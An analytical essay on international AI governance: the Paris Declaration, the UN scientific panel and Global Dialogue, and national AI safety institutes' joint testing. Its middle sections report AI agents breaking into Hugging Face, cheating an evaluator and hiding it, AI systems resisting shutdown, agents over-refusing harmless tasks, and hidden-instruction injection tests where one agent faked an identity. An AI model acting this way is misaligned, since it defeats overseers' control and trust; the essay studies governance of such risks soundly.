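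### From red lines to the Paris Declaration

In the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, scientists and public figures had already asked for firmer rules, urging governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. Such red lines would be part of a universal floor. They are attractive because a flat prohibition seems to need little interpretation, though how much it needs depends on the subject. The dangers supporters list include engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation and large-scale manipulation. Governments can agree fairly easily on what an engineered pandemic is, but a universal limit on disinformation or manipulation would quickly conflict with some countries' laws and customs about speech.

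In early December 2026 governments were still far from meeting that deadline. The fullest joint text since September is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on November 9. The signatories include France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were not on the September list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, but Google and Meta did not. The United States and China again did not sign.

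The declaration is more detailed than the September call but less ambitious about institutions. The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and create a public repository. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, even during training and internal use. The signatories also see value in agreeing on a classification of incidents and in sharing timely information about serious failures of control. The September call proposed an international institution, but the declaration proposes only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

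Governments would still interpret the rules. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, under the oversight of those authorities. A French regulator and a Japanese one could therefore approve different safeguards for the same model, and the declaration has no procedure for deciding whether either had fallen below a common minimum. Companies would also have some discretion, since they must support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The developer would make that judgment first, and a national authority could correct it only if domestic law gave it the power.

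Under this approach, national authorities can act on the next model without waiting for a treaty. They already have legal powers over the companies in their territory, and a new international body would lack such powers for years. Common tests and comparable results might also bring their interpretations closer together. The approach is weakest where a lenient government hosts a developer whose failures hurt people in other countries. The declaration recognizes the need for clear liability when harm crosses borders, but leaves the rules to each country's law.

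In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23, he asked countries to develop an inclusive framework within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports his warning that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology. His term ends on December 31, 2026, so a successor would have to complete the project.

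Much would depend on what "framework" and "oversight" came to mean. A risk management framework can be voluntary, and its overseers could then comment on bad practice but not rule on it. If states made the framework a treaty, they could give independent experts the power to interpret it. Those experts would be less open than the governments on the IAEA's Board to the charge of favoring their friends. Russia's demand for an intergovernmental process based on consensus weighs against giving experts that power, and the United States would have to drop its objection to global governance before it could join. The Secretary-General can propose such a treaty, but each state would decide whether to accept it.

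The leaders who signed the September call wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is close to the rule in the test dispute. State B could argue that, because the leaders listed oversight and control separately, watching a power grid and reacting afterwards is not control. But the call binds nobody, and the institution it describes would have no power to decide whether State B was right.

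## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The institution that the September signatories proposed does not exist yet, but the UN already has two bodies that deal with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) assesses the evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners once a year to discuss policy. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly created them on August 26, 2025, when it adopted the four-page resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

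### What the Panel may do

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesize and analyze existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one summary report a year, and in thematic briefs whenever the Panel considers them necessary. The resolution gives the Panel no power to inspect a data center or make a company hand over documents, so the Panel depends on what others publish or choose to share.

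The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The members may tell governments that a safeguard failed in a fifth of published tests, but they may not tell them to ban the models that rely on it. Interpreting binding rules would be hard to reconcile with this mandate. The Assembly created the Panel "to promote scientific understanding", and telling a government that a treaty forbids what it is doing is highly prescriptive, even if a lawyer might argue that the interpreter is only explaining what states have already agreed.

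However, "existing research" could include legal scholarship, and the Panel's first report covers human rights and governance as well as computer science. The Panel could therefore probably report that most scholars read a rule in a certain way. International courts may consult leading scholars when they determine the law, so such a summary could have some influence, although the Panel would only be describing other people's opinions.

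The Assembly also limited both bodies to "the non-military domain". A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied this limit only to the resolution itself. By July 17, a new draft had extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. The boundary will not always be clear, because an army and a hospital can use the same model. If the Panel follows the International Court of Justice's reasoning about UN organs in *Certain Expenses*, it will at first decide for itself whether a topic is too military, and the Assembly can correct it.

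### How the members got their seats

The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. The list must balance regions and genders. It may include no UN employees and no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so after they are appointed. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries.

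The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and most European governments voted in favor, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and US officials made a similar objection to global governance in September.

Negotiators had disagreed over how independent the Panel should be from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the Panel for giving administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from the technology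 industry, but Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly at big American technology companies.

### Why the resolution creates no duties on AI

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly may discuss almost any international problem and make recommendations about it. Unlike the Security Council's decisions, these recommendations do not bind member states. The Assembly has binding authority mainly over the UN's own affairs, such as approving the budget, creating subsidiary bodies and instructing the Secretary-General. Resolution 79/325 therefore has full legal effect as the Panel's founding text, but it can't oblige any government to regulate AI models.

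The Assembly "requires" something only of people who want a seat on the Panel. They must disclose their interests and commit to taking part. Otherwise, the Assembly "establishes" the two bodies, "requests" the Secretary-General to find candidates, "invites" its own President to appoint chairs for the Dialogue, and "encourages" states, companies and foundations to help pay for the work.

Paragraph 4 of Resolution 79/325 lists "robust human oversight" of AI systems "in a manner that complies with international law" as a topic for the Dialogue to discuss, along with open-source software and gaps in computing capacity. It does not require such oversight. Assembly resolutions can serve as evidence of customary law when they state a rule and states accept it as binding, but Resolution 79/325 states no rule on AI that could develop into customary law.

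The resolution also has no procedure for bringing a dispute to either body. The Panel's Co-Chairs may brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The Assembly held an informal meeting for such a briefing on June 19, 2026, as a United Nations (2026) transcript shows. A delegate could ask about another country's conduct at a briefing, but the Co-Chairs would have no duty to investigate or reply. UN News (2026) accurately describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

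### The first report and the first brief

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on July 1. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and aims to document disagreements among scientists as well as consensus. It covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to child safety and the reliability of AI systems. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes one finding: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The scientists also found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down.

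The Panel published its first thematic brief on September 21. The brief examines the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the research organization METR and wider research. The Panel's web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, traces the agents' activity to OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July. According to the summary, the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

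The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the accompanying press release, draws two lessons. The immediate one is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that the way companies now train agents can produce systems that form their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. The Panel concluded that stopping the agents this time did not ensure that humans could reliably control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and other fields as options for governments, but made no recommendations.

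### From a finding to a legal reading

In its brief, the Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Suppose a treaty requiring states to keep AI "under human control" had been in force that summer, and another government accused the United States of breaking it. That government would surely quote the brief. The agents had escaped their restrictions and nobody was directing them, so humans had apparently lost control and the United States had apparently broken the treaty.

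But the treaty's negotiators did not write the Panel's definition, and somebody would have to decide whether "control" meant the same thing in both texts. The definition might also help the accused. In ordinary English, a person who "cannot direct, constrain or stop" a system can do none of the three. People did eventually stop OpenAI's agents, so the United States could argue that under that definition they had never completely lost control. The accuser would answer that the treaty required states to keep control throughout, and that a crew that can drop anchor but cannot steer does not control its ship.

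The word "reliably" raises a similar problem. If engineers stop an agent within a minute in 997 of 1,000 tests, scientists can report that rate, its margin of error and the conditions that caused the three failures. They cannot tell from the data whether the parties to a treaty agreed to tolerate that failure rate. An interpreter might accept it for an agent that books flights and reject it for one with access to a virus laboratory, but would have to justify the difference from the treaty's wording and purpose.

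Treaties bind states, but the agents belonged to a company, so an interpreter would also need to decide whether the United States had promised to prevent every loss of control or only to supervise its companies with reasonable care. If the promise was only reasonable care, the Panel's finding about neglected cybersecurity would be useful evidence, but it would not settle how much supervision the treaty required of the government. The Panel may supply facts for each of these arguments, but its mandate does not let it choose between them.

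The panel's choice of words can still favor one side. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in the model. In their view, the system did "exactly what it was built to do" because its developers had given it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach that goal and left the rules weak. They also object to passages that seem to attribute motives to the agents, such as a willingness to make a "sacrifice" for the group. They prefer corporate liability, which does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

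They are right that such descriptions can draw attention away from the people responsible. But the brief also attributes the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access, and the Panel named poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The brief adds that applying civil liability to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care. Critics may find it timid to leave those questions open, but deciding what counts as reasonable care is a court's job.

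If, as the critics say, the agents did just what their developers built them to do, OpenAI could argue under the imagined treaty that they had remained under human direction all along. The Panel's account, in which agents adopt goals of their own, makes it easier to show that humans lost control but may make it harder to show that anyone was careless. Experts who agree on every event in the logs could therefore give a tribunal descriptions that lead to different legal results, and the tribunal could not avoid choosing between them by deferring to "the science".

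### The Geneva session

The Dialogue has even less formal power than the Panel. It meets for up to two days a year, and the resolution calls it a "platform" for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not provide for votes, decisions or recommendations by the participants.

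The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers. By either count, more than four fifths of the UN's members took part, far more than later signed the September call.

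According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the program scheduled an hour for the Panel's report after the opening ceremony, followed by speeches by governments and other participants. The thematic discussions followed the list in the resolution. The United Nations proposed four clusters: the social, economic, ethical, cultural and technical effects of AI; closing the gaps between countries; safe and trustworthy AI and how different countries' rules fit together; and human rights and human oversight.

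The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their summary on September 8. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), it runs to 18 pages and identifies areas of "emerging convergence". The first two, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, are that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks, and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines who benefits. Few governments would disagree with either. The Co-Chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

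A summary of this kind has little value for interpretation. Two ambassadors wrote it on their own responsibility and the governments did not adopt it, so even if a treaty on AI existed, an interpreter could not treat the summary as a subsequent agreement among states. It might show which arguments governments had made, but a government could disown any sentence it disliked. The Global Network Initiative records a related complaint from civil society participants at an event in Geneva, who concluded that UN forums allow people to exchange views but do not show how their contributions affect the outcome.

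### Who mentioned human rights

An EJIL: Talk! article examined governments' written statements from Geneva. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, or in those of Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for human-centered AI "grounded in international human rights law". The article concludes that states are divided over whether global AI governance should rest on human rights.

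This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A short speech has to leave things out, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which concerns human rights. The Group of 77 left out language that Uruguay, one of its members, uses, and joint statements tend to contain only what no member will oppose. The omission still suggests that the bloc did not consider human rights essential to its common position, and that a negotiator who wanted them in a universal floor would have to press for them.

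Existing human rights duties would still apply, however, if the Geneva dialogue did not mention them. Most states have ratified the main human rights treaties, and under the Vienna rules an interpreter must take account of other international law that applies between the parties. An interpreter could therefore read an AI treaty that never mentioned privacy partly in light of a privacy obligation that every party had already accepted. The division among governments matters more for how much each state may decide for itself. Governments that prefer to discuss development and access are likely to want minimum rules that cover physical dangers and leave speech, surveillance and culture to each state.

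The three authors thought that, of the recurring themes, only access to technology could produce real commitments. They found that the statements contained very little about a forum for stopping AI from becoming a threat to peace and security. If they are right, the Dialogue may first produce promises of computing power and training for poorer countries. These would be valuable but would give an interpreter of safety rules almost nothing to interpret.

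### New York in May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as Co-Chairs on October 16, 2026. The Panel plans to have its first full annual report ready for the session.

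The new Co-Chairs have a harder task than their predecessors. Under the resolution, they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The International Law Commission uses a similar phrase when it says that a later agreement between the parties to a treaty counts in interpreting it only if they share a "common understanding" of what the treaty's words mean. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, and a common understanding about priorities might be just a list of subjects, such as child safety or incident reporting.

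Still, governments would themselves agree on a text, which they did not do in Geneva. If they wrote that human oversight of AI includes the ability to intervene before serious harm occurs, the sentence would bind nobody, but negotiators might copy it into a later treaty. An interpreter could then consult the New York text as part of the circumstances in which states concluded that treaty. The Co-Chairs will have trouble getting agreement on anything so specific, because a single determined government can block a common understanding.

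The agreed text will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms. The Panel's members are appointed for three years, so the Assembly could change or end their mandate about halfway through.

### Is advice enough?

Supporters of the Panel's advisory role argue that scientists keep their credibility by staying out of decisions. The best evidence comes from panels that gave governments a larger role. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Oweke writes that its assessments take six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. No government or UN office has to approve the AI Panel's findings, and the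 Panel published its brief on the OpenAI case about two months after the events ended. It would probably work more slowly if each finding could put a state in breach of a treaty, because governments would then want to contest every line.

A legal role would also make the Panel's weaknesses more serious. Thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The September brief came out as an "advance unedited version", which is acceptable for a warning but would be alarming for a ruling. Having four members who work for big technology companies would be much harder to defend if the Panel could decide what those companies' governments had to do. The resolution also encourages the private sector to help fund the Panel, though donors must make their contributions public.

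The opposing view is that good advice may achieve nothing if nobody has to respond to it. The Panel warned in July that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Resolution 79/325 does not require any government to reply to a finding, explain why it disagrees or report what it has done. The Panel's independence may make this worse, because governments can treat its report as the opinion of 40 professors, whereas they cannot easily disown a climate summary they have approved line by line. Oweke similarly warns that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers.

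Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible because scientists can be kept out of legal decisions while somebody else makes them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons divided the work this way in 2021. Its scientific board described what aerosolized anesthetics do to people, and its member states decided what that meant for the police exception.

The UN's drug treaties separate scientific findings from legal decisions even more clearly. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, the World Health Organization assesses whether a drug is dangerous, and its findings are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body made up of governments, then votes on whether to control the drug, and may also consider legal, economic and social factors. An AI treaty could likewise make the Panel's findings on what a model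 can do conclusive and leave the legal decision to the parties. Governments could no longer reject an inconvenient test result, and the scientists would not have to act as judges. But because the findings would be conclusive, governments would be tempted to put friendlier scientists on the Panel, so the appointment rules would need to be much stricter than they are now.

### What would have to change

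The General Assembly can rewrite the Panel's terms of reference with another resolution, and could do so at the 2027 review. It could delete "non-prescriptive", add lawyers and let governments submit questions. The Panel could then give opinions on what the Assembly's own AI resolutions mean, or even what a treaty means. But the Assembly cannot make states accept those opinions, because it cannot give the Panel a power over states that the Assembly itself lacks.

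The Assembly has created judges who could bind it, but their authority covered only the UN's relations with its own employees. In 1949 it set up a tribunal to hear disputes between the UN and its staff, and the International Court of Justice held in 1954 that the Assembly had to pay the compensation the tribunal awarded. The Assembly has the power to regulate the UN's relations with its staff, but it has no comparable power over national AI laws.

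A treaty could give the Panel or the Dialogue the authority to interpret its rules. The states that ratified it would have to name the body, specify who could bring questions to it, and accept its answers as binding. The Assembly would also have to let the body take on this work and, if the treaty covered weapons, lift the restriction on military AI. The Dialogue would need a further change because its participants include companies and campaigners as well as governments. All of them could still speak, but only the treaty's parties could adopt an authoritative interpretation, so that part of the meeting would become a conference of the parties.

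Without any change to either body, the Assembly may also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and could attach the Panel's reports as evidence. The Assembly could authorize the Panel to ask, but the Court answers such bodies only on questions within the scope of their activities. In 1996 the Court refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the organization's work concerned the weapons' health effects and not their legality. A scientific panel would face the same objection, so it would be better for the Assembly to make the request.

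Any of these changes would need more support than the two bodies seem to have now. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported that Russia had proposed the text, which supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Most European states had approved the Panel's members nine months earlier, so the 57 votes against the draft do not mean that 57 governments want to abolish the Panel. But if governments cannot agree on a resolution that supports two advisory bodies, they are unlikely to agree soon on giving either one final authority to interpret a treaty.

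In the test dispute, State B could ask the Panel for evidence on how often engineers catch a grid model's mistakes before they cause a blackout, and the Panel could choose to write a brief about it. The Panel could not decide whether catching mistakes after the model makes them counts as human control. State B could seek support for its reading in New York, but State A could prevent a common understanding by refusing to agree.

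## The network of national AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes run their own tests on models, whereas the UN's scientific panel works from research that others have published. Ten institutes and government offices compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network has no binding rules to interpret and no power over any developer. But if a future rule forbids models with a dangerous capability, somebody will have to test for that capability, and the choice of test will largely determine which models the rule covers.

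### Members, status and a new name

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of May 2024, in which governments said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the statement and were potential members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). No treaty sets conditions for joining, so no country has a right to join.

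The members launched the Network in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations". A joint statement by agencies creates no duties in international law. Members seem to decide by consensus, and an institute that disagrees can keep testing in its own way.

The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego. The United Kingdom also became coordinator at that meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the National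 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) wrote that the center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for good measurement science. Most governments advocate for their own interests in international bodies, but that role makes the center harder to accept as a neutral judge of another country's model.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. They plan more, with particular attention to AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Before the network launched, Adan, Guest and Araujo had suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that members seek consensus on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks. The document the members completed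 is a guide to running automated tests, a much narrower subject.

### What the members can do at home

Most of the institutes cannot order a developer to do anything. Japan's institute supports the government with surveys, studies of evaluation methods and work on standards, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The American institute planned to test advanced models before release, but it was part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so it needed the developers to agree. NIST's parent, the US Commerce Department, can restrict exports, but through a different bureau. South Korea's general AI law lets the science ministry, not the safety institute, order a company to correct a violation.

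The EU's AI Office is the exception because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI law against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and impose fines. The AI Office also does technical work for the Network. In a 2025 exercise, it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The same office could therefore help develop a test in the Network and later use it to decide whether a company had broken the law.

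### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same results, and they did not. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes two disagreements with different causes.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Singapore's institute measured the model's accuracy at 89.9 percent, the United Kingdom's at 94.8 percent and the United States' at 96.4 percent. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that their programs differed in how they extracted the model's final answer and in how much text they let the model write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

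The other concerned SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, to see whether the model will invent one. The United States reported a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. The teams had prompted the model differently, and this time none had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, the British with no worked examples and the Singaporean with four. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions for this test.

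Each approach is reasonable. The American score is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. But if a law let hospitals use only models that scored at least 80 on this test, the model would qualify in the United States and fail in Britain and Singapore, even though the three institutes agreed on what each had done.

### When graders disagree

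The Network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States was not among the nine members that took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models worked with simulated tools in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed only if it refused them. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent was supposed to ignore that instruction.

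The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. Agents failed for unsafe behavior, but also for refusing a harmless task and, in some cases, for being unable to operate their tools. A regulator therefore could not treat every failure as evidence of dangerous behavior.

Human annotators and two other AI models graded the agents' work. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Some of the disputes resembled questions in criminal law. Several agents started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. The humans counted this as partial compliance and failed them, while some of the AI judges passed them because the harmful act was incomplete. Another agent created a fake identity and used it to apply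 for a Social Security number while remarking that the exercise was a simulation, so graders have to decide whether that remark excuses the act.

The participants recommended that testers agree in advance on what counts as a pass in ambiguous tasks. They gave the example of sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Whether this is harmless depends on privacy law and medical custom, which differ between countries, so a common answer would leave each country less discretion.

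In the cybersecurity tests, which the United Kingdom led, the choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else the testers varied, including the instructions, the tools and the computing budget. The stronger of the two models succeeded in about 10 percent of attempts on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and in about 67 percent on Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. A developer could therefore cite Cybench to argue that the model was poor at hacking, while a critic could cite Intercode to dispute that.

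### How a test can decide what a rule means

A hypothetical treaty forbids the release of any model with a "dangerous capability" for cyberattacks. An annex defines such a capability as solving more than half of 100 agreed hacking tasks. Two institutes test the same model and give it ten attempts at each task. It solves 30 tasks every time, 40 tasks three times out of ten, and the remaining 30 never.

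One institute counts successful attempts. The model succeeded in 420 of 1,000, or 42 percent, so the developer may release it. The other institute counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. By that count the model solved 70 of the 100 tasks, so the treaty forbids its release.

Both methods are defensible. The average shows how reliable the model is and is the better guide if a failed attack sets off an alarm, but an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's best-practice document, would support either institute's method. It suggests average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and it lets the evaluator choose the objective.

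A lawyer using the Vienna rules would probably prefer to count any success, since the treaty's purpose is to prevent attacks. The result would then depend on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task once in a hundred tries on average, it has about a 10 percent chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 63 percent chance within a hundred. Many models would cross the line with enough attempts, so the interpreter would have to decide how persistent an attacker the treaty was meant to cover. The developer could also cite the drafting history if the negotiators had chosen 50 percent while looking at averages.

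Test results can also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on, so the Network's guidance tells evaluators to record whether they switched them off. A model that refuses to hack until somebody removes its safeguards will show the capability in one test and appear to lack it in the other. Testing without safeguards seems right for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove them, but less obviously right for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

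The treaty's drafters could avoid some of these disputes by putting the full method in the annex. But tests become less useful as models improve, and the Network warns in its guidance about benchmarks on which the top models all score too high to tell apart. Whoever replaced the 100 tasks with harder ones would make the 50 percent limit more lenient without changing the treaty's text. The capability thresholds in the September call by world leaders would have the same weakness.

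The Network has not tried to take on this role. Its guidance expressly leaves out the interpretation of results. It also leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people cause harm, the tests a rule on dangerous capabilities would need most.

### Beef, sardines and voluntary standards

A voluntary method could still gain legal force if a binding agreement incorporated it by reference. The best-known example is the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards that a commission of governments has adopted since the 1960s under the UN's food and health agencies. The standards are voluntary, but the WTO's agreement on food safety measures, which took effect in 1995, names the Codex Commission as the source of international standards on food safety. WTO members must base their own measures on those standards where they exist,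 unless they have a scientific justification for stricter protection. WTO law presumes that measures conforming to the standards are lawful.

The WTO's Appellate Body considered how much force this gives the standards in *EC – Hormones* (1998). The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, although five of the six hormones were safe under Codex standards when farmers used them properly. The panel that first heard the case decided that a measure "based on" a standard had to conform to it. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying it would not lightly assume that states had meant to make voluntary standards binding. The EU still lost, because it had no adequate risk assessment to support a stricter rule.

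In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged an EU rule that allowed only one European species to be sold as "sardines". A Codex standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. A separate WTO agreement, on technical regulations, requires members to base their rules on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body found that the EU had not based its rule on the Codex standard, and the EU changed the rule in 2003.

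The EU also complained that the panel had not asked the Codex Commission what its own standard meant. The Appellate Body replied that the panel could have asked but did not have to. The Commission therefore had no authority to interpret its text, even though the text had gained legal weight.

Trade law also uses Codex standards in a way that is poorly suited to AI safety. A country must justify being stricter than the standard but is not punished for being more lenient at home, so the standards work more like a maximum than a universal minimum. A treaty on AI would have to reverse this by requiring every state to test at least as strictly as the common method and leaving each free to be stricter.

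Legal weight also changed how governments behaved in the Codex Commission. The Commission adopted the hormone standards in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, and approved limits for another growth drug, ractopamine, in 2012 by 69 votes to 67. The three institutes that tested Llama could share their code and correct their errors amicably partly because no company's sales depended on the result.

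### Who could give the Network's methods legal force

No treaty or national law appears to do this yet, and WTO law is unlikely to. The WTO's agreement on technical regulations covers goods, but many companies sell AI as an online service. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body also held that a body that admits new members only by invitation is not an international standardizing body under that agreement, so the Network probably would not qualify.

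National regulators are a more promising route. The Paris Declaration leaves safety standards to national authorities, so an authority could recognize the Network's guidance and enforce it under its own law. In the text published by Government.nl, the signatories also acknowledge that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable.

California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish how they incorporate international standards and best practices into their safety frameworks. A company could cite the Network's guidance there, although the law does not name it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is linked a little more closely to the guidance, which mentions in a footnote that the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer could argue that it met this requirement by following the guidance, and the AI Office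 would decide whether that was enough. For detailed requirements, however, the EU's AI law relies mainly on the EU's own technical standards.

A future AI treaty could give the Network's guidance legal weight, as the WTO agreements did for Codex standards. It would need to name the Network, specify whether states must follow its methods or only use them as a starting point, and identify which version applies. The choice of version matters because the Network can revise its guidance whenever its members agree. If the treaty referred to the latest version, ten institutes could change the legal duties of every party, whereas a fixed version would keep the parties in control but might soon leave them with an obsolete test.

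### The case for a network

A network can work quickly. The pilot test took about two months, and the members published two larger exercises by the following July, all without needing a parliament to ratify anything. The work also went to people who can run a model and read its logs, which few diplomats know how to do.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments could come to depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. He wants to build expertise in many places before creating a central institution. He compares this with the internet, where separate organizations manage technical standards and addresses and no single body governs the whole.

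The comparison works well for expertise. If several institutes can test a model, a company cannot easily dismiss all of them, and the mistake in the Llama test was found because three teams had done the same work. The comparison works less well for compliance. Companies follow internet standards because a device that ignores them cannot communicate with other devices. A developer whose model fails a safety test has no such reason to accept the method and may gain by choosing a different one, so customers, insurers or regulators would have to insist on the common test.

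### Who runs the tests

The Network has only ten members, and China and India are not among them. China launched its own counterpart to the safety institutes in February 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Chinese developers would have little reason to accept a test that the Network's members agreed on without China. States outside the Network also seem to have no formal way to ask it for a test or to contest a result.

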